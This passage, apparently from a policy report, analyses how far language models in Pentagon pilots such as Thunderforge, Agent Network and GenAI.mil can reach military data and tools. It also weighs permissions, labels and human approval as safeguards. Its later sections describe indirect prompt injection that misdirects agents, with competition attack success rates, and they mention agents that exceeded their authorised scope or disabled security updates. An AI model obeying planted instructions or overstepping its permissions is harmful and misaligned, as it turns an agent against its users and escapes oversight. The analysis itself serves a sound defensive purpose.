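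A limit on the purposes a model may serve, such as "no mass surveillance", does not determine which data and tools it may use. Someone who controls the platform has to choose limits on data and tools, and these will be imperfect, blocking some harmless work and letting some surveillance through. But an auditor can check them. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether any tool returns individual records from purchased location data, whereas compliance with "no mass surveillance" depends on what thousands of officers have in mind. If developers want terms that outsiders can verify, they would do better to ask for some limits on data and tools.

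The ban on fully autonomous weapons is easier to translate into tool permissions, because it concerns the step where a person must decide. A customer could require confirmation for every action type that sends orders to a weapon and stop automations from submitting those actions. But someone would have to identify every such action, including those that reach a weapon through another system, and officers could still approve requests without checking them.

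### The Pentagon's reply

The department says it doesn't want to do what the developers fear. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Yet it would not put Anthropic's limits in writing. Its agreement with OpenAI shows that it will write down some limits, as long as they stay close to existing law.

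The department objects to a company adding its own limits and then interpreting them. Michael wrote in March that the risk from Anthropic grew when it insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In his view, this gave the company an "operational veto". The vagueness of the limits helps his case, because if a contract forbids "mass" surveillance without defining it, the department can't be sure in advance whether the company will object to the agent that counts phones. Precise limits on data and tools would remove much of that uncertainty, although Michael would presumably still reject any that went beyond the law.

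The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That risk is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready, but a weaker reason to punish a company that announces its conditions beforehand, since the department can plan around a restriction it knows about.

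Michael repeated the charge on CNBC on November 20. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", and that companies supplying the department therefore can't use Claude for their work. This doesn't match the final offer described in Judge Lin's order, which kept only the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Michael may have meant other terms, such as the commercial policy. He also said that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". Earlier in the year, it had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

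In principle, the department could have chosen a narrower remedy by limiting Claude's reach, keeping it for logistics and paperwork but cutting it off from systems where Anthropic's limits might get in the way. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. If that is true, the department probably had no ready list of the systems Claude was connected to and what it did in each. Without one, neither the department nor a developer could set such a limit with much confidence.

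## How much models have been allowed to reach in planning and targeting pilots

There is no public list of the military systems that language models can read or act on. Public information comes mostly from individual programs, three of which are documented well enough to compare. Thunderforge is a prototype for writing and testing war plans. Agent Network scans military data for developments that a commander may want to act on. GenAI.mil serves the department's everyday unclassified work.

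Each side's case depends partly on how wide this access is. Palantir's rule that a model reads only what its user may read is easiest to apply when an officer asks a question and gets an answer. The Pentagon's claim that the customer should decide depends on someone accountable having chosen the connections. Anthropic's and OpenAI's worries are more justified if models search large stores of data unprompted or trigger actions that nobody has approved.

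### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, picked Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a planning software project. The first users were to be planners at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, who turn large volumes of reports into plans and orders, often under time pressure. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise those reports, draft the plans, and run automated wargames to compare the risks of different courses of action.

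It is unclear which language models do this work. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) credits Microsoft with providing the language model technology, while Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reported that both Microsoft and Scale would supply models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as well as its own, so knowing that Microsoft is a supplier isn't enough to tell which developer's usage policy might apply. Scale also recommends mixing models from several sources, and may have changed the models in Thunderforge since then.

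Less is known about which data Thunderforge can reach. DIU and Scale told Breaking Defense that it would handle classified information at multiple levels. The article also lists information that planners typically need, such as potential target locations, readiness reports, bridge load limits and ammunition stocks, but the list describes military planning in general, not Thunderforge's feeds. *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's excerpt of a 2025 IEEE Spectrum article, describes querying internal databases as something the system would "ultimately" do. On its marketing page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, Scale claims that its products connect to classified data on SIPRNet and on JWICS, the network for top secret intelligence, but does not say whether Thunderforge uses either connection.

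Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (January 2026) described feeding live sensor data into planning as "not yet a capability". The year before, in policy recommendations quoted in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), the company wrote that agents could already gather intelligence by "constantly monitoring for new information", and that it was working on the first instance through Thunderforge. Both statements could be true if those agents monitored written reports rather than live sensor data. But Scale was urging the government to buy more AI when it made the earlier claim, so its later, more modest account is probably more reliable.

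### How Thunderforge's agents call a simulator

The tools are the best documented part of the program. Scale describes three layers: an interface where planners type questions, agents that can call servers and summarise the results, and simulation models that the military has validated. One of the first simulators in the system is SAFE-SiM, developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It can model a campaign from the seafloor to space faster than real time.

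Planners normally depend on a small corps of specialists, called operations research and systems analysts, to run such models. A run can take days and produce results that are hard to interpret, so in a crisis the modelling is often the first part of planning that a staff drops. With agents, a planner could start a run without a specialist. In an invented case, it might go like this:

1. A planner asks what happens to the resupply of an island base if its main port closes on the third day of a war.
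2. An agent turns the question into inputs that the simulator accepts, such as the port, the date, the ships available and the fuel in store.
3. The agent sends these to the simulation server, which runs the scenario and returns figures.
4. The agent reports that the base would run out of fuel on day nine.
5. A second agent changes some of the inputs, for example by sending half the ships to another port, and starts more runs. The planner then compares the results.

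Scale says such systems could run hundreds of thousands of variations. That number is easy to reach, since five inputs with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. It is unclear whether Thunderforge has run that many. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (January 2026), Scale executives Tadross and Jonker wrote that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

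A simulation does not move any real ships, so this kind of tool is much safer than one that can submit orders. Its weak point is that a planner who sees only the agent's summary may miss problems that an analyst setting up the run by hand might notice, such as a month-old fuel figure or a simulator that wasn't built for this kind of port. Running the scenario another 10,000 times would repeat these errors.

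Thunderforge's design partly answers one objection to using language models for such work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that a model performs a limited number of operations per token and therefore can't reliably handle tasks that need more, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. In Thunderforge the simulator does the heavy calculation, but Sikka's objection would still apply to choosing the inputs and explaining the results, which are the parts a planner without specialist help is least able to check.

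Anduril, a defense technology company, supplies another component, Lattice. Scale describes it as modelling and simulation infrastructure, and Breaking Defense as a data-sharing system. Lattice gives the agents another place to test a plan if Thunderforge uses it only for simulation, but they might also be able to read the current positions of forces if Thunderforge uses it to share data. Scale expects planning agents to eventually have access to all of the department's hundreds of modelling tools. SAFE-SiM alone works across several levels of classification, so someone will have to decide which results each planner may see.

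Scale leads the configuration and DIU has staff at both commands, but it is not public who approves a new database or simulator. In a general explanation of how agents work in its January paper, Scale describes a central coordinator that gives each agent only the access its job requires. Scale does not say that Thunderforge is set up this way.

Scale also promised that the agents would always work "under human oversight". Breaking Defense expected them to produce drafts for staff officers to review. But the agents can start further simulations by themselves, so the officers approve a plan and not each tool call behind it. Scale wants to go further by moving commanders from being "in the loop", where they approve every step, to "on the loop", where they supervise the system and step in for the most important decisions. Both count as human oversight, although a commander "on the loop" may check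 very little.

### Thunderforge's status in 2026

Thunderforge appears to have remained a pilot. In May 2025, Defense One (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command was about to add it to its exercises, and the command tested some of its functions in a tabletop exercise that June. Scale reported testing at both commands in January 2026. Scale's July paper *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which urges NATO to adopt similar systems, refers to agents "piloted today" and, two pages later, to agents "already working in U.S. combatant commands". DIU had planned to offer Thunderforge to other commands if it did well, but a press summary from October 2026 still mentions only the original two.

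That summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), also contains the only performance figure. It reports that a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary credits Breaking Defense but promotes a Scale eBook, and Scale uses the same number in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Without the tester's name, the number of teams or how the testers judged quality, the figure is weak evidence that Thunderforge works, and it doesn't show what the agents could read.

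In May 2026, the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract to analyse data and support decisions, five times the size of the company's previous one, according to *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026). The contract is with the CDAO, not DIU, and it doesn't show that Thunderforge has moved beyond a prototype.

### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a program with much wider access. It is one of seven "pace-setting" projects in Hegseth's January AI strategy, and the CDAO leads it with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options within seconds.

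The department did not name a language model. It credited "frontier AI companies" but identified only Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that makes software for coordinating agents. Agent Network may well use the same models as Palantir's MSS, but nobody has confirmed it. Emil Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, and that its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

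The announcement is just as vague about data and tools. "Defense intelligence and operational systems" could mean a dozen feeds or several hundred. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand across systems and teams. An agent could do some of this by reading and summarising, but it would also need write access to send requests to other units or update their records. The department has not said whether the agents have write access.

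Officials want units to use agents from a common network instead of building their own. That should make it easier for the CDAO to track which agents read which systems, but a badly chosen permission on a shared agent would affect every unit that uses it.

The department's central statement on human approval is that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This clearly rules out an agent that picks a target and fires on it, but it is less clear whether it rules out an agent that decides which targets a commander gets to consider. Suppose the agents find 400 vehicles that could be part of an enemy supply column and offer the commander three of them as options. She makes the final choice, but the agents have already set aside the other 397. The department might call this sorting rather than selection, though a commander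 with only a few minutes would find it hard to tell the difference.

MeriTalk reports that one of the first uses will be "predictive targeting". The article does not define the term, which might mean forecasting where a known target will go next or forecasting what will become a target. A wrong forecast could waste a sortie in the first case and put an innocent person on a target list in the second.

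It is also unclear how much of Agent Network was running in June. The department said it had launched the program, but it described most of the benefits in the future tense and promised testing "throughout development and fielding". It did not publish a list of the systems the agents read, the account they use to read them, or any limit on how long they keep the data.

Secrecy explains some of this, but companies have said more about smaller pilots. US special operations planners used agents from Danti, a start-up, in the exercise Trojan Footprint 26. Danti said the agents worked through unclassified satellite and radar imagery, open-source data, maritime information, signals and news, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*. Vannevar Labs' *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025) lists the data used in a classified pilot less precisely.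 Vannevar's agents simulated enemy behaviour for a 2025 exercise using open-source signals, operational patterns and geopolitical conditions, and test users could reach the application on JWICS in under four weeks. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that the Pentagon could describe Agent Network's data by category without exposing a source.

### Standing access and access per question

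An agent that scans continuously has standing access, so it can keep reading a source even when no one has asked it anything. A planner using Thunderforge has access per question. When she asks about a port, the system fetches what it needs to answer, then stops reading until she or an agent working on her question needs more.

The first difference is volume. If ten officers each ask an assistant 20 questions a day, it answers 200 a day. An agent that checks 50 sources once a minute makes 72,000 checks a day, and no person will ever look at most of them.

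Standing access also lets an agent read data without a specific need for it. When an officer asks about a port, a reviewer can judge from her question whether she had a reason to see the answer. When an agent watches all the ports in a region, the same general reason covers everything it reads. The Pentagon's test of a "valid purpose" for sharing data then becomes much easier to pass and much less informative. The developers' ban on mass surveillance also becomes harder to apply, because an agent could go through data about thousands of Americans while looking for something else.

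When access is granted per question, the platform can use the permissions of the officer who asked. A scanning agent runs without anyone asking a question, so it needs its own account or someone else's. In Palantir's commercial product, a scheduled agent runs with its owner's permissions. If Agent Network works the same way, an agent's owner might have access to far more than the commander who receives the alert, and someone would have to decide whether the alert reveals too much.

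An officer who asks a question knows to expect an answer, but silence from a scanning agent may mean that nothing has happened, that the agent missed something, or that a filter hid the relevant record. The agent's builder can lower the alert threshold, but commanders will then get more false alarms and may start to ignore the alerts.

A strong argument for standing access is that officers can't ask about a threat they don't know exists. A missile unit that leaves its base at three in the morning may be gone before anyone thinks to look for it, and an assistant that only responds to questions is nearly useless for catching such a departure in time.

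In January, Scale described a system still in development, called "agentic alerting", that would combine standing access with the power to act. An agent that detects a disturbance through a ground sensor could direct a camera or a drone to look at the same spot. Redirecting a camera is minor compared with a strike, but a drone sent to one place stops watching another, and under this design a person would not necessarily have chosen between them.

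### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has far more users than the two pilots, but its models have less confirmed access to data and tools. The department announced it in December 2025 for over 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil followed on August 31. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

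The department described ChatGPT Mil's core features as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (assistants with saved instructions), and said others would follow. A user can therefore give the model data by uploading a file. The list does not include a connection to a military database or a tool that changes records in another system. The people who configure these assistants are largely the ones who use them. The output is mostly text, so a person has to copy it into an email or a form before it affects anything.

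Accounts of whether personnel can build AI agents on GenAI.mil seem to conflict. The CDAO claimed in June that personnel had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and on July 23 its GenAI.mil task force trained Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build them. Yet in September an unnamed official told Vincent, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model.

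The most likely explanation is that the CDAO and the official meant different things by "agent". The CDAO may count any assistant that someone has set up with instructions and a few files. The official wanted something that could work inside other software, and also complained about not having GenAI.mil in an email inbox. The official was comparing the platform with a personal Claude subscription, which could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. These complaints are all about connections to other software, which an assistant that only answers from uploaded files doesn't need.

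The sailors may have been using a different product, since the caption to the Navy's photograph of the training does not name the software. Some users may also have received new features before others. But if the CDAO's June count was even roughly right, and the CDAO was not using the word "agent" loosely, some people could very probably build agents in September.

The huge number of these assistants is less alarming if most have no outside connections, but they can still spread data. A personnel clerk might upload a roster of 5,000 sailors to an assistant, then share the assistant with an office where only two people should see the roster. The platform's sharing rules would determine whether the others could access it.

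Supervision will matter more as the department adds features. A Pentagon intelligence security official welcomed the chance for people to build their own agents, but told Defense One that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. That may be too pessimistic about a first check, since 17 people spending ten minutes on each agent could look at 200,000 in about a year. But the builders could change their agents the next day, and ten minutes is not long enough to trace what a tool does in another system.

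### The programs compared

| | Thunderforge | Agent Network | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2025 | June 2026 | December 2025 |
| Model | From Microsoft and Scale, unnamed | Unnamed | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil, Grok |
| Data | Classified planning data; live sensor feeds not yet in January 2026 | Intelligence and operational systems, unlisted | Unclassified; files that users upload |
| When it reads | When a planner sets a task | Continuously | When a user asks |
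| Tools | Simulators, including SAFE-SiM | Not public | No outside connections among the core features listed for ChatGPT Mil |
| Who configures it | Scale, with DIU | CDAO, with Palantir and Lumbra | CDAO for the platform, users for their assistants |
| What a person approves | The plan | "Every decision", undefined | Any use of the output |
| Main gap | Which databases | Which systems, and under whose account | What later features will connect to |

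The announced reach of models has grown, from Thunderforge, a prototype that works on a planner's question, to Agent Network, whose agents read intelligence around the clock. That difference could partly be because one is for planning and the other is for keeping watch. Changes within each program are better evidence of a trend. Thunderforge had gained at least one major simulator by January, and Scale wants to add live data. GenAI.mil went from one developer's model to three in nine months, and the department has promised more features. When Michael described the move away from Claude in MSS, he discussed which company supplied the model and did not suggest that the new models could read less.

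Models' access has grown mostly in what they can read. None of the three programs has a publicly documented tool that lets a model give orders to a military unit. Their known outputs are simulation results, options and text, which a person still has to turn into action. For now, these programs provide less support for the fear that a model will direct weapons by itself than for the fear that it will search too much data.

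Agent Network is also the hardest of the three to fit into Palantir's argument, which depends on there being a user whose permissions apply. The Pentagon has not said who that user is when the agents are scanning.

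## Whether the permissions contain a model that works as an agent

When an agent does have a known user, integrators argue that the platform contains it. The agent can read only what that user may read, and it can change data only by asking the platform to run a predefined action. Even when both rules work as designed, a secret can leak or a bad order can go through, because the platform applies the rules only when the agent makes a request. They have little effect on what a model does with data it has already read. They also depend on somebody having set the permissions properly, the agent working for its user, and officers looking at actions before confirming them.

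### What happens after the model reads a record

A filter on records or fields only controls what a query returns. Palantir tells customers that the returned rows carry no tag that later software could use to reapply the filter. If an AIP Logic function fetches the rows with a tool, the model can summarise them, reword them or pass them on through any of its outputs, with "no remaining association to the source policy". The filter also stops applying when an action copies data from one object type to another or when a user exports a file.

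In an invented example, Captain Haddad is one of six officers who may see reports from human sources. Her agent can query those reports and use an action called "Create daily note". All 300 people in the headquarters can open the daily notes, so the agent could copy a report into a note where people who may not see the report can read it.

1. According to Report 212, a customs clerk at a port counted 12 missile crates on Tuesday night. An object policy hides the report from everyone except the six officers.
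2. Haddad asks the agent for a note on the port. The platform runs the query with her permissions, so the policy lets Report 212 through.
3. The platform places the report in the model's input. The policy no longer applies to the text.
4. The model writes, "A customs clerk saw 12 missile crates unloaded on Tuesday", and requests the action.
5. The platform checks whether Haddad may create daily notes. She may, so it creates a new object containing that sentence.

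Every permission check gave the right result, but 300 people and any agents they run can now read about the clerk. If the note leaks to the other side and only one clerk was on duty that night, the source is in danger.

Palantir answers that "the access guarantee holds", since nobody used the platform to read a source record they weren't entitled to. That is true, and Haddad could have made the same mistake by typing the note herself. No software can fully control what a cleared reader repeats. But an officer who has handled sources for years would probably have left out the clerk. The model has less to go on because the filter doesn't mark the text it passes along. Unless Report 212 itself carries a warning, the model can't tell that only six people may see it, while the weather forecast next to it is open to everyone. An agent that writes a note every morning also has many more chances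 to make this mistake than an officer who writes one occasionally.

Some of the platform's other controls would have prevented the leak, at a price.

| Control | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|
| Object policy on the reports | No, because Haddad may read them |
| Marking or classification on the dataset behind the reports | Yes, if it carries over to the note, which the other 294 people then can't open |
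| The same marking, left off the list approved for language models | Yes, because the platform blocks Haddad's request and she has to write the note herself |
| Leaving the source's identity out of the query tool | Only if the identity has its own field and doesn't also appear in the report's text |
| Requiring confirmation | Only if Haddad notices the clerk |

Palantir recommends marking the dataset behind a filtered view, so that the filter and the marking both apply. The examples in its manual involve datasets, columns and resources inside a project. None of them shows whether a marking on a report carries over to text that a model writes from it, and then to a new object that an action creates from that text. A military customer would be wise to test this with a harmless record first.

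Even if the marking carries over perfectly, it makes the daily note useless to most of its readers. The note might contain nothing sensitive, but the platform can't determine that, so someone with permission to stop the marking has to read the note and decide. This brings back much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Customers may be tempted to drop the marking and keep only the filter, but Palantir warns against this because the filter, unlike the marking, doesn't follow the data.

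By this test, the integrator's argument holds only in a narrower form. A customer can keep data from spreading after a model has read them, but must decide beforehand which data need this protection and accept that agents will be less useful to the people using them. Filters alone are enough only when it doesn't matter where the information ends up.

### Controls that nobody had turned on

In September 2025 an Army official found that a prototype of the battlefield system Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) had almost no working limits on access. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril had won a $100 million contract that July to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

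Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, was the authorising official for the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system. In a memorandum dated September 5, he wrote, "We cannot control who sees what". He found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed review. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetected access.

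He also described a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

The parts of the memorandum that reporters quoted do not concern language models. But the rule that a model reads only what its user may read protects data only as well as the user's permissions do. If every user on a system can open everything, an agent run by a private can read as much as one run by a general, so the rule protects nothing even when it is followed.

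Anduril replied that the memorandum was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems as a normal part of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memorandum was part of a process that had helped the Army sort through and reduce the weaknesses. Gaps are reasonable to expect in a prototype a few weeks after the contract, and a review is supposed to find them.

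Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, responded by accusing whoever leaked the memorandum of bad faith. He said the company had fixed the problem by turning on features that its Lattice software already had, "which were not part of that initial prototype", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). If he is right, the software could control access, but the Army was testing it without those controls. Something similar could happen with Palantir's commercial product, because its classification controls, scoped sessions and action logs all stay off until someone turns them on. An integrator's list of security features is therefore weak evidence of which controls are active in a particular deployment.

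The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memorandum for a different reason. He told reporters that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that the officials should have called the right people together and talked. A conversation may well fix a problem faster, but it leaves no record for the next official to check, and without the memorandum the public would not have known that the controls were off.

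The Army has since moved from the prototype towards delivery. In June 2026, after trials with two infantry divisions, it adopted Lattice and Palantir's Foundry for NGC2's shared data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

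These improvements mostly address Chiulli's complaint about unsafe software. None of the measures that officials described to Axios shows whether a soldier's access now matches his clearance and job. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers, so the Army may well know. It could publish a simple figure without revealing secrets, such as the share of test users who could open something they weren't authorised to see.

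Letting soldiers log in only once could make permissions matter more. An early version of the tablet software made them type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders persuaded the vendors to require a single login and run further security checks in the background. The change was plainly necessary, but anyone who picks up a logged-in tablet gets its owner's permissions, and any agent on it would run under them too. The background checks therefore have to detect when someone other than the owner is using the tablet.

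Blame for the open prototype is also hard to assign. Anduril built it, Army officials set the schedule, and soldiers were due to test it later that month. *Lost in Definition*, a CSIS policy brief on AI agents, argues that this difficulty is normal when software advises a military staff. The brief spreads responsibility for a failure among the designers who specified access permissions, the commanders who decided how to use the system and the institutions that set up oversight. It recommends recording in advance what each system may start by itself and who answers for it. For an agent, that record would have to include the person who last checked its users' permissions.

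### Labels that have to be right

Even a platform with every control turned on can only enforce the labels it has. If an officer marks a secret report as unclassified, the platform will give it to everyone and their agents will summarise it, even though every control is working as designed.

The Pentagon admits that its labels are often wrong. According to a public notice in August 2026, hundreds of officials use outdated software to decide what to classify, so error rates are high and they often classify too much. The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. In 2025, the rules for labelling data on networks that American forces share with allies were incomplete. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) recommended that the department's chief information officer write a policy setting standards for tagging and labelling data on those networks.

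On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for managing sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department has six months to start a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that a piece of information is secret, and until now only specially designated officials could make one.

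Feinberg blamed current procedures for misclassifications that trap vital data in separate systems. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification. He thought most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He was more worried that software could misclassify things faster than people do, and that an ally with weak security might receive a mislabelled document before anyone caught the error.

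Even if ACME got only one page in a thousand wrong, processing the whole paper backlog would produce 140,000 wrong labels. Officials might make far more mistakes on the same pages, so the fair comparison is with them. But officials' mistakes vary from person to person, whereas software that misjudges one report will tend to misjudge every report of that kind. Errors in original decisions are more serious because staff copy those decisions onto every later document that uses the information.

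Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can piece together a secret from several documents that were each safe to release. Labelling individual documents faster does not prevent this.

If the pilot works, AI may assign some of the labels that keep data away from language models. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which models ACME uses. A sensible precaution would be to let the software raise a classification automatically but require an official to approve any reduction. Mistakes would then mostly cause delays instead of exposing secrets, though this would do little to reduce the overclassification that Feinberg wants to end.

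### Text that misdirects an agent

Permissions are also set on the assumption that an agent works for its user. A language model receives its instructions and data together as text, and it cannot reliably tell an officer's request from a sentence in a retrieved document. If that sentence reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The person who wrote the document doesn't need an account on the platform, because the agent acts with the officer's permissions.

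Military platforms are unusually exposed to hostile text because intelligence work consists largely of reading what other people have written. An agent that reads foreign news, captured files and intercepted messages gets much of its input from people who would like to mislead it, whereas a company's agent may occasionally come across a hostile email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement. It reports a public competition where 464 people tried to misdirect 13 leading models, mostly from 2025, in 41 invented situations. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare in 18 situations, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular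 harmful action. In 34 of the situations, an attack also failed if the agent's visible reply revealed it.

The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Anthropic was among the companies that helped design the competition, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

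Even low success rates like these matter because an attacker can try again. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need 8 tries for an even chance of at least one success against the weakest model and 139 against the strongest, and an intelligence service could produce 139 documents in a day.

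A real attacker would have a harder job than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action they wanted it to take, and got immediate feedback and prize money. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often such attacks work in real life. On the other hand, they did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and newer models may do better or worse. No comparable figures are public for the models on classified networks.

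### How far permissions limit the damage

Integrators can reply that a misdirected agent still has only its own tools and its user's permissions, and that the platform can enforce these limits without detecting an attack. This is a strong argument, and a good reason not to rely on the model's own judgement.

Permissions work less well against harm that falls within the agent's normal job. The organisers of the competition chose such harm deliberately. In one case, an agent sorting email marked a message about an important contract deadline as read, so the user missed it. Both the user and the agent were allowed to mark messages as read. Similarly, an agent that may reassign drones could leave a convoy unwatched without breaking any of the conditions on that action.

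The Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They warn of a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that somebody with fewer permissions manipulates into doing what they could not do themselves. In their example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An intruder who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

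Palantir's design avoids some of these mistakes. The agencies criticise a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. An agent that runs under its user's permissions does not have this problem. The agencies also warn against systems that check permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result, whereas Palantir's platform checks the conditions of an action when someone submits it. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee without the necessary rights gets a software-update agent to delete security logs. Under Palantir's rule, the platform would refuse because the employee isn't allowed to delete the logs.

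The protection is weaker for an agent that works unattended. Palantir's scheduled automations run with their owner's permissions, so whoever writes the report that triggers one can influence an account with far more access than their own. The joint advice's example of a compromised tool then seems quite close to a military case in which an enemy's document takes the tool's place.

The agencies also recommend that organisations in any setting never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA encouraged defence sector organisations to adopt this advice. Less than two months later, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which involves continuously scanning intelligence systems. That does not seem to be a low-risk or non-sensitive task.

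The advice isn't binding, and the Pentagon could argue that it is too cautious for a war, since a command without an agent may miss an attack, while a company that delays its purchasing agent by a year loses only some money. That argument may justify accepting the risk, but it doesn't show that permissions have removed it. The agencies evidently think some risk remains, since they recommend both strict permissions and low-risk tasks.

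In addition to permissions, developers can train models to resist planted instructions, and operators can filter a model's inputs and outputs. Neither defence is reliable enough alone. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to the defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of zero. A seller's claim of a zero failure rate therefore means little unless the testers kept adapting their attacks to the defence.

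The third kind of defence is to design the whole system assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled. For example, a builder could prevent the agent that reads foreign documents from doing anything except passing a few fixed fields, such as a place and a date, to the agent that can task a drone. A sentence planted in a document could then do little. The second agent could still receive a false location, just as intelligence officers have always received false reports.

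An agent can also go wrong without an enemy interfering. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and turns off security updates because they require a restart. In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents. These were part of a series of failures of human oversight that Lawrence connects with growing calls to regulate the technology.

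### The officer who confirms

When permissions don't stop a bad action, the last safeguard is the person who has to approve it. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies behind the joint guidance also want human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions. The Pentagon and Palantir both say that it remains in place for targeting.

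Approval can fail if people get used to agreeing with the software, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer who has accepted 200 sound recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and less reason to spend ten minutes checking it. CSIS lists overreliance and loss of expertise among the risks of putting agents into a planning staff, and asks whether junior officers feel able to question a machine's recommendations. A captain who rejects a recommendation may have to explain the delay to a colonel, while accepting it requires no explanation.

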